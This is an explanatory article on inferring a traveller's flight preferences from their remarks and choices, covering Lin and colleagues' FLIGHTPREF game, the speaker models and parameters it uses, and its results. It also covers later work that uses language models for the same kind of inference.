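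| Model | JetBlue fan | Big spender | Bargain hunter | Thrifty fan | Mean JetBlue weight | Mean price weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined (α = 0.5) | 0.419 | 0.194 | 0.032 | 0.355 | 0.774 | −0.016 |
| Action-only (α = 1) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | +0.167 |
| Reward-only (α = 0) | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.375 | 0.875 | −0.188 |

The action-only model infers a taste for expensive flights that the traveller never expressed, because the flight they asked for happened to be the most expensive and the model can't use their description of it as "JetBlue". The reward-only model errs in the other direction. Its mean price weight is negative, and it doesn't account for the traveller asking for the highest fare on the list. It also gives 6% to the bargain hunter, who wouldn't have wanted flight A.

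The combined model puts the price weight close to zero. That doesn't mean it has found a traveller who is indifferent to price, since it gives 19% to somebody who enjoys paying more and 35% to somebody who would rather not. (What to book while this is unresolved is a separate decision.)

The combined posterior is an average of the other two rows, weighted by how well each term predicted the remark. For "JetBlue", the action probabilities add up to 1.5 and the reward probabilities to 1.6, so the even split at α = 0.5 becomes 48% action and 52% reward. The model therefore sorts remarks to a small extent, giving the action term more weight when hardly anyone would use the remark to describe their tastes. But the action term depends only on whether the words lead to the right flight. A long complaint about Delta and American also identifies the JetBlue flight, so it gets at least as high a probability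 under the action term as "the JetBlue one".

### Replacing the invented probabilities

To get the probabilities, Lin and colleagues trained neural networks on remarks from their booking game. The networks use BERT, an early language model from Google, to turn each remark into a list of numbers. One network measures how well a remark matches each flight, which gives p_refer. Another measures how well the remark matches a set of preference weights, which gives p_reward.

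The second of these was harder to train because nobody had labelled whether a remark like "cheapest one please" described a general taste or just pointed at a flight. Lin and colleagues trained the network alongside a model that predicted the remark from the chosen flight. The training estimated how likely each remark was to be of either kind, and the network for p_reward learned less from remarks that the chosen flight already explained.

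Their game also had far more than four kinds of traveller. Eight features with five possible weights each make 390,625 combinations. They approximated the posterior by *importance sampling*, which draws many sets of weights at random and counts each one in proportion to how well it explains the remark.

They then used the mean weights as the estimate. Because the reward function is a weighted sum, a flight's average score across all the possible travellers equals its score under their average weights, so the eight average weights are enough to rank flights by expected score. This doesn't work for some other reward functions, for example if a traveller refuses any fare above a limit and the assistant also has to guess the limit.

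### Adding later remarks

On the traveller's next list, the JetBlue flight costs 0.5 and two flights on other airlines cost 0 and 1. The traveller says "JetBlue" again. This time "expensive" would identify a different flight, so only "JetBlue" identifies the JetBlue flight. Both fans want that flight, while the big spender and the bargain hunter want the others. The action probabilities are 1, 0, 0 and 1, in the same order as before. Averaging them with the reward probabilities gives 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.8. The assistant multiplies these by the posterior from the earlier remark and rescales.

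A later list has two JetBlue flights, at 0 and 1, and a flight on another airline at 0.5. The traveller says "cheap". The thrifty fan and the bargain hunter both want the cheaper JetBlue flight, and the JetBlue fan, who doesn't care about price, is equally likely to want either JetBlue flight. "JetBlue" fits two flights and "cheap" only one, so a traveller who wants the cheaper JetBlue flight says "cheap" two thirds of the time. After averaging with the reward term, the probabilities of "cheap" are 0.217, 0.05, 0.733 and 0.483.

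| Remarks so far | JetBlue fan | Big spender | Bargain hunter | Thrifty fan | Mean JetBlue weight | Mean price weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "JetBlue" | 0.419 | 0.194 | 0.032 | 0.355 | 0.774 | −0.016 |
| "JetBlue", "JetBlue" | 0.561 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.422 | 0.983 | −0.199 |
| "JetBlue", "JetBlue", "cheap" | 0.371 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.622 | 0.992 | −0.314 |

Repeating "JetBlue" nearly rules out the big spender, mainly because the traveller passed over a more expensive flight. The action-only model's price weight also drops at this point, from +0.167 to −0.25, so it no longer wrongly indicates a preference for high fares. "Cheap" then makes the thrifty fan more likely than the JetBlue fan. The bargain hunter fits "cheap" best, but the two earlier remarks keep the probability of that type below 1%. The order of the remarks doesn't affect the final row, since it only changes the order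 of multiplication.

Lin and colleagues multiply complete posteriors, one from each remark, which works because their prior is uniform. The posterior from one remark alone is

p(θ | uᵢ, Mᵢ) = p(uᵢ | θ, Mᵢ) × p(θ) / constant

A uniform p(θ) is the same number for every θ, so it disappears when the assistant rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

With any other prior, multiplying posteriors counts the prior once for every remark. In the Bayes' rule example, one remark raised the probability of an enthusiast from 20% to 75%, and a second raised it to 97%. The 75% posterior is odds of 3 to 1, and multiplying it by itself gives 9 to 1, or only 90%, because the 20% prior is counted twice. An assistant that stores posteriors can correct this by dividing out the prior once for every remark after the first.

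Either way, the calculation treats each remark as new evidence, but Lin and colleagues noticed that people keep mentioning the same prominent features from round to round. If somebody says "JetBlue" every time partly out of verbal habit, the model's confidence will end up too high.

### Setting α

Lin and colleagues set α to 0.5 for every remark. In the worked example, the price weight after a single remark of "JetBlue" is negative at 0.5 but turns positive once α passes about 0.55, so its sign reflects the choice of α more than the traveller's preferences. The JetBlue weight is much more reliable, since it is at least 0.667 for any α.

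An assistant could instead treat α as unknown. Sumers and colleagues do this with the speaker's horizon in their mushroom experiment, giving each possible horizon a prior probability and adding up the results:

p(θ | u, M) ∝ Σ p(u | θ, M, H) × P(H) × P(θ)

The same approach makes no difference for α after a single remark, because the speaker model is linear in α and averaging over the possible values gives the same answer as using their mean. The approach starts to help after several remarks by one traveller, when the assistant can learn whether this person tends to describe their tastes or just point at flights.

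The purpose of a remark also differs between the two speaker models. In Lin and colleagues' model, each remark serves either present or future benefits. The speaker in the mushroom model weighs the two together, and so favours a remark that serves both. "The JetBlue flight" may well be such a remark.

### Setting β

β = ∞ is unforgiving. In the worked example, the action-only model gives the bargain hunter a probability of exactly zero. If the traveller really was a bargain hunter who had misread the fare, no later remark could correct the mistake, because zero times anything is zero. At β = 1 the same model would leave the bargain hunter at 11%. The combined model leaves 3% even at β = ∞, thanks to its reward term.

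Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found in simulations that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. Their proofs attribute this to people's mistakes. If a person never makes one, their true weights remain among the best explanations of their choices at any β, but the probability of a mistaken choice under those weights shrinks exponentially as β rises. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side, or measuring β by giving people known preferences to act on. In their experiments, four sets of preferences with five responses each were enough for a useful estimate of β.

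Lin and colleagues' players were in much the same position, with their weights in front of them. They nearly always asked for the best flight, which is a good reason to use β = ∞ in the game. But real travellers have no list of weights to consult, so a booking assistant should use a lower value.

The mushroom experiment has a similar parameter for how carefully people choose their words, but the advice to err low doesn't hold there. The listener that inferred the horizon did best with the parameter set to 3, earning 0.94 points per future patch, compared with 0.85 at 1 and 0.91 at 10. This may be because the listener also chose its mushrooms with some randomness, so weaker estimates made its choices worse. An assistant that always books the top-scoring flight wouldn't have that problem.

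A single β for every remark may be too crude. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing β to give less weight to judgements that a bias has probably distorted. For example, a booking assistant could lower β when the cheapest flight was at the bottom of a long page. Doubling β has the same effect on choices as doubling every weight, so β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the weights.

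The Boltzmann rule is partly a convention. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives it from basic principles, but the proof relies heavily on a form of the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which the paper describes as a strong assumption. In its usual form, this principle holds that adding an option doesn't change the relative chances of choosing the others. It fails for the Delta flight listed under two flight numbers.

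### What else the traveller could have said

The probability of a remark depends on the alternatives to it, so the designer has to choose those alternatives. Suppose the designer of the worked example had left out "expensive". A big spender describing their tastes would then have only "JetBlue" and "cheap" to choose from and would say each half the time. With the other travellers' probabilities rescaled in the same way, the combined model's JetBlue weight falls from 0.774 to 0.688, and its price weight rises from −0.016 to +0.108. The model again wrongly infers a taste for high fares, because the evidence against it was that the traveller could have said "expensive" and didn't.

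Including remarks that the traveller would never have thought of is just as risky. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes they saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging and paying more. In simulations with paths across a grid, most such errors were harmless, with a median loss of zero. The losses were worst when the robot wrongly believed that the best option was available to the person, and the person also had options that the robot didn't know about. In extreme cases the robot concluded the opposite of the truth. The experiments used actions, but the same formula applies to words. If an assistant assumes that everyone knows to ask for "the refundable fare", it will take a traveller's silence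 as a sign that refunds don't matter to them.

Lin and colleagues took their alternatives from the short remarks in their training data that contained no digits. This guarantees that the alternatives are things people actually say. Leaving out digits also makes sense, because "the $64 flight" is useless as an alternative when no flight on the list costs $64.

A language model can also supply the alternatives. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests speakers in a game where one player gives a clue to a position on a scale. Its model compares 32 possible clues, scoring each by multiplying the probability that a language model would produce the clue by the probability that a listener would guess the position from it. The first probability would be a useful addition to p_refer, which doesn't account for whether anybody would naturally say the words.

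### The prior

A uniform prior was right for Lin and colleagues' game, because they drew the players' weights at random with equal chances. It describes air travellers poorly, because few of them like high fares for their own sake. Lin and colleagues suggest modelling this in future work.

A more realistic prior for the worked example might be 30% for the JetBlue fan, 5% for the big spender, 35% for the bargain hunter and 30% for the thrifty fan. With this prior, after a single "JetBlue" remark, the price weight is negative even in the action-only model (−0.154), and it is −0.217 in the combined model. The action-only model's earlier mistake therefore came as much from the uniform prior as from ignoring the words. Including the wording still helps, because it lowers the probability of a big spender from 7.7% to 3.8%.

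### Assuming the wrong kind of speaker

No amount of data about choices can fully replace an assumption about how people choose. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reviews results showing that many combinations of preferences and decision-making habits explain the same behaviour. For example, a bargain hunter who reliably chose the worst flight by their own standards would also have asked for flight A. It therefore matters how badly a wrong speaker model can mislead the assistant.

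Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare two assumptions. A *literal* person simply acts on their preferences, while a *pedagogic* person acts so as to teach the robot what those preferences are. A robot can interpret behaviour in either way. Milli and Dragan prove that the results always rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
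2. literal robot, pedagogic person
3. literal robot, literal person
4. pedagogic robot, literal person

The proof takes one step for each neighbouring pair. By definition, a pedagogic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot can't improve the result. Also by definition, a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. A literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot can't improve the result either. It is therefore safer for a robot to take a pedagogic person literally than to assume that a literal person is teaching.

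They tested this on data from 60 people who had steered through grids where each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them two points. Some people earned only their own points. The rest also earned whatever a learner would score after watching them, which gave them a reason to teach. As expected from the proof, the pedagogic robot did worse with the people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with those who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with the people who were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant.

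Part of the explanation is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. In simulations where 70% of people followed it and the others were literal, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The best single mixture for the whole group was half literal and half pedagogic, but individuals tended towards one or the other. Lin and colleagues' α = 0.5 could likewise suit travellers as a group but few of them individually.

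The worked example allows a similar comparison. A traveller who is only identifying a flight resembles Milli and Dragan's literal person, and one who is describing their tastes resembles the pedagogic person. The table shows the average probability that each model assigns to the right traveller after one remark, if all four travellers are equally common. Guessing would give 0.25.

| What the traveller is doing | Action-only model | Reward-only model | Combined model |
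|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a flight | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Describing their tastes | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Here too, the worst result comes from inferring a preference from words that only identified a flight. The combined model is never the best, but its worst result is better than the other models' worst results, which is a good reason to use it when the assistant can't tell what the traveller is doing. Different invented numbers could change this order. The proof doesn't settle the order either, because Lin and colleagues' reward term isn't built as an improvement on their action term.

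In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) found the same danger in simulations with mushrooms. When the speaker was thinking only of the patch in view and the listener assumed a longer horizon, the listener generalized too far and did worse than one that took the words literally. A listener that inferred the horizon avoided this problem. In the later experiment with people, it did slightly better than a listener that knew the true number of patches (0.94 against 0.93), because the participants didn't follow the theory exactly.

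Errors about how people choose can also be serious. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that a robot inferred a biased person's preferences far less accurately when it treated them as Boltzmann-rational than when it knew about the bias. In one example, a person looks only a few steps ahead, so they see only the nearer of two rewards and head for it. A robot that assumes they saw both will wrongly conclude that the nearer reward can't be worth much less than the other.

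Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They construct cases in which a tiny error in the model of the person produces a huge error in the inferred weights, but these cases require the person to deviate from the model at exactly the choices the robot happens to see. Under a smoothness condition (*strong log-concavity*), the expected squared error in the weights is at most a constant times the error in the model, so a better model gives a tighter guarantee. But a mixture of two speakers can break this condition even if each speaker satisfies it, so the guarantee doesn't automatically cover the combined model.

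A speaker model that predicts remarks more accurately isn't always better in this sense. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small example, adapted here to flights. Three JetBlue fans and six bargain hunters each make a remark. Two fans say "JetBlue" and one says "the early one". Two bargain hunters say "the early one" and four say "cheap". An accurate model has bargain hunters saying "the early one" a third of the time, while an inaccurate one has them saying it two thirds of the time. Both are right about the fans. If a traveller says "the early one" and the prior is uniform, the accurate model gives each type a probability of 50%. The inaccurate model gives the bargain hunter 67%, which is closer to the truth, since two of the three people who said it were bargain hunters.

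The inaccurate model does better only because its error offsets an error in the prior, which is uniform even though the group has twice as many bargain hunters as fans. With a prior of one third for fans and two thirds for bargain hunters, the accurate model also gives the bargain hunter 67%, while the inaccurate one gives 80%, which is too high. A designer who improves the speaker model but leaves a poor prior in place can therefore make the assistant worse, and would not notice by checking only how well the speaker model predicts what travellers say.

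## Testing the calculation on remarks made by people

To check whether the calculation recovers a traveller's preferences, researchers need to know what those preferences are, and no real traveller can supply eight exact weights. Lin and colleagues therefore assigned weights to the people in their experiment and measured how well each model recovered them from what those people typed. The study, published in 2022, used language models that are very small by current standards. Another team reused the remarks in 2024.

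### The FLIGHTPREF game

Lin and colleagues collected the remarks in an online game called FLIGHTPREF. They recruited players in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paired them at random. One player played a customer and the other a new personal assistant who booked flights to the customer's business meetings. Each pair played six games of six rounds, and the customer had new preferences in every game.

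Those preferences were eight weights, which a computer drew at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Four were for airlines (American, Delta, JetBlue and Southwest). The others were for price, number of stops, length of the longest stop, and how long before the meeting the flight arrived. Only the customer could see the eight weights.

In the first round, both players saw three flights, and the customer typed a remark describing the one that scored highest under their weights. Every later round brought three new flights, and the assistant could either guess which one the customer wanted or ask for another remark. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong guess lost 100, and asking deducted 20. After a wrong guess, the customer also had to describe the right flight. A random guess would lose 58 points on average, so the assistant had good reason to ask until they had learned something about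 the customer's preferences.

The players earned $4 for half an hour, plus 20 cents for every 25 points. The bonus gave customers a financial reason to choose words that would still help in later rounds. The instructions also encouraged this by telling customers to hope that the assistant would eventually book the right flights without their help.

The 813 games produced 2,568 remarks, or about three per game. Some are as short as "jetblue one". Others, like "anything but american", exclude an airline and leave the rest open. A few customers tried to describe all their weights. One wrote "i really like having long stopovers, so i can rest or sightsee", apparently inventing a reason for a preference the computer had assigned. Even the long remarks rarely show how much of one feature the customer would give up for another.

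Lin and colleagues set aside the 91 highest-scoring games for evaluation and developed their models on the rest.

### Training the networks

The *base listener* is the network that predicts which flight a remark refers to. BERT turns the remark into a long list of numbers, and a smaller network turns each flight's eight features into a list of the same length. The *inner product* of two lists is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and it measures how well the remark fits the flight. The model converts the inner products for the three flights into probabilities, using the same exponential formula as the logit rule. For example, inner products of 3, 1 and 0 give the flights probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Training adjusts both networks to raise the probability of the flight the customer wanted.

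The *base speaker* matches remarks to preference weights in the same way, but its probabilities have to add up to 1 over remarks instead of flights. No program can list every possible remark, so during training the program compared the true remark with the others in its batch of 32 and with up to four altered copies. It made each copy by replacing a feature that the remark mentioned, for instance changing "jetblue" to "delta". Machine learning researchers call these copies *hard negatives* because they are wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. Without them, a network could do fairly well by learning that a remark was about airlines but not which airline.

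To allow for remarks that only point at a flight, Lin and colleagues treated the kind of remark as a *latent variable*, meaning something the data don't record and the training has to estimate. They trained the base speaker together with the network that predicts remarks from the chosen flight, using the formula

p(remark) = s × p(remark | weights) + (1 − s) × p(remark | chosen flight)

where s is the estimated share of remarks that describe preferences. Suppose s is 0.5, and a remark has a probability of 0.02 given the weights and 0.18 given the flight. The weights then account for only a tenth of the total, so the base speaker learns little from that remark. They dropped the network for the chosen flight after training, because reasoning backwards from the base listener gave better results.

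Lin and colleagues made the predictions steadier with two adjustments at test time. They divided the base speaker's inner products by 3 before converting them to probabilities. This flattens the probabilities, so one remark changes the estimate less. (The 84%, 11% and 4% in the earlier example would become 53%, 27% and 20%.) They also averaged the probabilities from five copies of each network, each trained from a different random starting point.

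The program then estimated the customer's weights by importance sampling. If it randomly drew only two sets of weights, with JetBlue weights of 1 and −0.5, and the remarks were three times as likely under the first set, its estimate of the JetBlue weight would be 0.625. The program estimated all eight weights at once in this way.

### Held-out accuracy

Lin and colleagues tested each estimate on 1,000 randomly generated lists of three flights. *Held-out accuracy* is the percentage of these lists on which the estimated weights pick the same flight as the true weights. Random guessing would score 33%.

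The thrifty fan from the worked example, with a JetBlue weight of 1 and a price weight of −0.5, shows how the measure works. After one remark of "JetBlue", the combined model's mean weights were 0.774 and −0.016, and the action-only model's were 0.667 and +0.167. Here are the flights that each set of weights would pick from three new lists, with prices again running from 0 to 1:

| New list | True favourite | Combined model | Action-only model |
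|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue at 1, Delta at 0, American at 0.5 | JetBlue | JetBlue | JetBlue |
| Delta at 0.2, American at 0.6, Southwest at 1 | Delta | Delta | Southwest |
| JetBlue at 0.3, JetBlue at 0.9, Delta at 0 | JetBlue at 0.3 | JetBlue at 0.3 | JetBlue at 0.9 |

The combined model scores 100% on these lists, and the action-only model scores 33%. The combined model's price weight is much too close to zero, but it has the right sign, which is enough for these lists. If the choice also involved weighing price against stops and arrival times, the size of the weight would matter too.

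This measure has the advantage of ignoring errors that never affect a booking, such as halving every weight. Lin and colleagues also measured the distance between the estimated and true weights, which is 0.56 for the thrifty fan when the estimate is 0.5 and −0.25.

But held-out accuracy counts all wrong picks equally, whether the flight was nearly as good as the favourite or the worst on the list. It also tests only the mean weights. Two models could have the same accuracy even if one was far too confident, and overconfidence matters a great deal when an assistant is deciding whether to ask before it books.

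### The results

The table gives the average held-out accuracy over all evaluation rounds, so it mixes estimates based on one remark with estimates based on several.

| Source of the weights | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% |
| One weight known exactly | 43.0% |
| Two weights known exactly | 51.5% |
| Action-only model | 52.8% |
| Reward-only model | 57.8% |
| Combined model | 59.1% |
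| Three weights known exactly | 60.2% |
| Whichever of the action-only and reward-only models did better that round | 62.9% |
| Four weights known exactly | 64.7% |

The combined model beat the action-only model by 6.3 percentage points. This is the main result, because the action-only model represents the earlier systems. The wording contained information about preferences that the chosen flight didn't.

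For comparison, Lin and colleagues included models that were given the exact values of a few randomly chosen weights and no information about the rest. The combined model did almost as well as a model given three of the eight weights. It need not have got three weights exactly right to do this, because customers tended to mention the features with the most extreme weights, and a rough estimate of those can help more than the exact weight of a feature that hardly matters.

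Still, 59.1% is low for an assistant that books without checking. Under the game's scoring, an assistant that always guessed at that accuracy would lose about 26 points a round, which is worse than the 20-point penalty for asking.

The gain over the reward-only model was 1.3 points, or 13 more correct picks in 1,000. Lin and colleagues found the difference statistically significant at the 5% level using a *paired bootstrap* test, which repeatedly resamples the results and compares the two models on the same cases each time. This cancels out much of the variation between easy and hard cases, so the test can detect a difference this small even though each model's average has a standard error of nearly one point. But rounds from the same game share a customer and a set of weights, so the rounds in these 91 games provide less independent evidence than the same number of rounds from separate games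 would.

The 62.9% comes from picking the more accurate of the two simpler models in every round. No real assistant could do this, because it requires knowing the true weights. Lin and colleagues take this result as a sign that a better way of combining the models could improve accuracy. But some of the improvement is probably luck, because picking the better of two imperfect estimates after seeing the answers raises the average even when neither model suits the remark better.

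#### Words early, flights later

The combined model's lead over the action-only model was generally largest after few remarks. A single choice among three flights reveals little about eight weights. At best, it cuts the 390,625 candidate sets of weights to a third on average, so six choices would still leave more than 500. A remark can cover several features at once, and because customers tended to mention the features with extreme weights, even a short remark often concerned something that would affect later bookings.

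As the remarks accumulated, the combined model's lead over the action-only model tended to shrink, and its lead over the reward-only model tended to grow. Customers kept mentioning the same features, so a fourth mention of JetBlue added little. But each new list involved a new trade-off, and the choice gave evidence about every feature, including those the customer never mentioned. In one round, the customer's words gave information about price and stops but didn't mention arrival time. The action-only model inferred that a positive weight on arrival time would explain the choice, and the combined model learned about all three features.

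The combined model was significantly better than the action-only model after any number of remarks, but significantly better than the reward-only model only after five or more. That second result rests on fewer than 50 cases, because Lin and colleagues pooled fewer than 25 with five remarks and fewer than 25 with six. The experiment therefore gives good reason to use the traveller's words after one remark, when an assistant would first need to infer preferences, but no clear evidence that also considering the flight improves the inference.

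Some remarks strongly favoured one model. The reward-only model was 52 percentage points more accurate on a long remark that began "if i had a choice", and the action-only model was 37 points more accurate on "the cheaper the better". The second result is surprising because the remark sounds like a general preference rather than an instruction to choose a particular flight. A likely explanation is that it mentions only one of the eight features, while the chosen flight also gives evidence about the other seven. The number of features a remark covers may therefore matter as much as whether it sounds like a preference or an instruction.

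#### Considering what the customer could have said

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the speaker model was worth the trouble. A simpler program could go straight from a remark to the weights that match it best, without asking what else a customer with those weights might have said. An example with invented matching scores shows how the two methods can disagree:

| | "JetBlue" | "cheap" |
|---|---|---|
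| Traveller A | 4 | 12 |
| Traveller B | 3 | 1 |

If the traveller says "JetBlue", the simpler method compares 4 with 3 and gives traveller A a probability of 57%. The speaker model first calculates how often each traveller would say "JetBlue", which is 4 times out of 16 for A and 3 times out of 4 for B. With equal priors, this gives B a probability of 75%, because A would more likely have said "cheap".

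Lin and colleagues tried two versions of the simpler method. One used the trained base speaker but compared its scores across preference weights instead of remarks, and it reached 53.6%. The other, a network trained from the start to predict weights from words, reached 52.7%. The fairest comparison for these versions is with the reward-only model, which also uses only words and reached 57.8%, an advantage of 4 to 5 points for the speaker model. Lin and colleagues give the advantage as 5 to 6 points, but their figure is for the combined model, which also uses the chosen flight. Adding the flight gained the combined model only about a third as much as the 4 to 5 points.

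#### The cost of picking the wrong flight

One reason the flight added so little is that the models often identified the wrong one. Customers described the flight they wanted but never clicked on it, so the base listener had to infer which flight they meant, and it was right only 74% of the time. In the other rounds, the calculation could count a flight the customer didn't want as evidence of their preferences. For example, if the base listener takes a request for the cheapest flight to mean the most expensive one, the action term will favour the conclusion that the customer likes high fares.

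Lin and colleagues estimated the effect of the base listener's mistakes by skipping every round in which it picked the wrong flight. This increased the combined model's lead over the reward-only model after six remarks from about 2 points to 6. Identifying the rounds to skip required the true weights, so an assistant couldn't do this by itself.

An easier solution for a booking website, which Lin and colleagues also suggest, is to let the traveller click on the flight they want. In practice the assistant often finds out which flight that is anyway, because a traveller who asked for JetBlue will object to a Delta ticket. The game therefore probably underestimates how useful knowing the chosen flight would be in a real booking system.

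### How far the results apply to real travellers

The customers in the game had their preferences in front of them as eight numbers. They couldn't be unsure what they wanted, change their minds or make up a preference after seeing the list. Their preferences were also weighted sums by design, as the models assumed. The experiment tests whether the models can find the weights when they exist, but not whether weights describe real travellers well.

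The random weights also made some customers unrealistic. Two of the five possible price weights were positive, so about 40% of customers preferred higher fares, the same share that preferred lower ones. The game therefore can't show how much a more realistic prior would improve each model.

Evaluating on only the 91 highest-scoring games makes the test easier. To score highly, a pair needed either a customer who explained things well and an assistant who understood, or some lucky guesses. Clear remarks help the models that use the wording, so both the 59.1% and the lead over the action-only model may be higher than they would be for typical games. A traveller who types "the JetBlue flight" between meetings is more like the customers in the other 722 games, and even those customers earned a bonus for being informative.

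The experiment also has no human score to compare with the 59.1%, because the human assistants faced only the next list in their game and could ask for help instead of guessing. The new lists were random, whereas real fares follow patterns, such as nonstop flights often costing more. The experiment covered only one kind of purchase, with three options at a time. Lin and colleagues expect people's choices to be more informative in more complicated settings, where it is harder to put exact trade-offs into words.

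### Using GPT-4 to find the features that matter

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used the FLIGHTPREF remarks for a different purpose in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. They started from a standard method in which a person compares two options and a program learns a reward function from the answers. AI companies use such comparisons to train language models through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A comparison shows which option the person prefers but not why, so Peng and colleagues added two more sources of information.

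One method was to ask about individual features, such as which of the two fares the person preferred. The other was to ask the person what mattered in the comparison and assume that anything they left out didn't matter. The program then swapped the values of the omitted features and treated the person's choice as unchanged.

In October, the traveller chose JetBlue at $300 over Delta at $200. If they mention only the airline, the program adds an imaginary comparison in which they choose JetBlue at $200 over Delta at $300. The real comparison alone could reflect a preference for JetBlue or for high fares. JetBlue is more expensive in the real comparison and cheaper in the imaginary one, so only the airline explains both choices. If a remark mentions one of eight features, swapping every combination of the other seven between the two flights gives up to 127 extra comparisons.

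The method assumes only that the unmentioned features didn't matter for the values in this comparison, so a traveller who ignores a $100 difference may still care about a $400 one. But the extra comparisons push the price weight towards zero, which is wrong for a traveller who prefers low fares but decided that JetBlue was worth the higher fare. Asking about each feature separately can correct this, since that traveller would say they prefer the $200 fare.

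For the flight experiment, Peng and colleagues sampled 20 sets of weights from FLIGHTPREF, along with the customers' descriptions of them. They gave each description and the list of eight features to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, which marked each feature as relevant or not. They split each choice among three flights into two comparisons, between the best flight and each of the others, and ignored the order of the rounds. The answers to the comparisons came from the known weights, not from people.

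GPT-4 therefore marked which features mattered, but not the direction of the customer's preference. It would mark American as relevant for both "anything but american" and "like american airlines best", and the program had to learn from the comparisons whether the customer liked the airline. Lin and colleagues instead relied on the words for both relevance and direction.

The full method learned accurate weights from fewer comparisons than the standard method, averaged over five training runs for each set of weights. Peng and colleagues give the flight results only as learning curves. They also measure the probability the model gives to the best option, so their results can't be compared with the 59.1%. The full method also uses answers about individual features, so its lead doesn't show how much the remarks contributed. The experiment does show that a general-purpose language model could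 turn untidy remarks into something a learning program could use, without any training on the remarks.

FLIGHTPREF is a hard test for the assumption that unmentioned features don't matter. Each weight had a one in five chance of being zero, so on average 6.4 of the eight features mattered to a customer, and most remarks were too short to mention that many. In a separate simulation, Peng and colleagues varied how many of a mushroom's six features mattered, and their method helped most when only one did. Real travellers may well be closer to that case, with a few strong preferences and little interest in the rest.

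To find out whether people would find the extra questions tiresome, Peng and colleagues tried them on 36 people, who each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. Twelve only compared mushrooms, twelve also compared individual features, and twelve did both and described what mattered. The second group found the task harder than the first group did, and took longer. The third group showed no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time, even though they had more to do. With only twelve people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in effort.

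### Later work

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of a current language model on the FLIGHTPREF remarks. Later research has used the flights without the remarks. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025) has the language model learn from the user's earlier choices, and *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* uses the same simplified task. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps all eight features in its tests of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but gives the models five past choices instead of anything the customer said. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) uses written preferences about flights, but they are ready-made general statements such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority."

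Lin and colleagues released their data and code, so a new test would be fairly easy to run. A current language model would probably identify the right flight more often than the base listener, which did so 74% of the time, but it might do worse on the weights. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, language models without special training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option, which would be wrong for more than half of the customers in this game.

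## Getting a language model to update its estimate

Lin and colleagues trained their networks on remarks from a single game, so anyone using their method for hotels would have to collect new remarks and retrain the networks. A general language model can link "nothing at dawn, please" to the departure time without such training, but this does not mean it can also combine evidence from several bookings.

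### Three ways to use the model

The simplest method is to give the language model the whole conversation and ask which flight to book. Nobody has to choose features or write a reward function, and the model can consider anything the traveller mentions, such as a bad knee or a dislike of Newark. Its training text also gives it a rough idea of what most travellers want. But its estimate of this traveller's preferences is only implicit, so a designer can't inspect it, and nothing guarantees that a third booking will change it by the right amount.

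Another way is to have the language model interpret the remark and an ordinary program update the probabilities. For the October remark, the model might report that the traveller wants the first flight, mentioned the airline favourably and left out the fare. The program would then apply Bayes' rule to the preference weights. Peng and colleagues did part of this by having GPT-4 mark the relevant features. Dong and colleagues wrote prompts that ask a model to estimate, from the traveller's history, the probability of each possible attitude to a single feature. The program's updates are correct as long as its inputs are, and a designer can read the weights. However, somebody has to list the features in advance, and a remark about a feature that isn't on the list, such as legroom, is lost.

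The remaining way is *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a set of examples. Here the examples show the answers from an explicit Bayesian calculation, and the model learns to imitate them. The designer needs the calculation only for a simple setting that can supply examples, and can then try the tuned model in settings where nobody could write the calculation down. However, fine-tuning requires access to the model's internal parameters, and it produces an approximation that is hard to check.

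### Five rounds with a simulated traveller

Qiu and colleagues tried all three on a simplified version of the flight game in a 2026 *Nature Communications* study. Their travellers give only the number of the flight they prefer, never a remark like "I'd like the JetBlue flight", so the study covers learning from choices but not from words, which the original problem also requires.

Each of a traveller's weights takes one of the same five values as in FLIGHTPREF, but there are only four features (departure time, duration, stops and price). That makes 625 combinations, or 624 without the traveller who cares about nothing. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights and recommends one. The traveller then confirms the recommendation or names the flight they wanted. After every round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new lists of flights, without revealing the answers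 or including the tests in the conversation.

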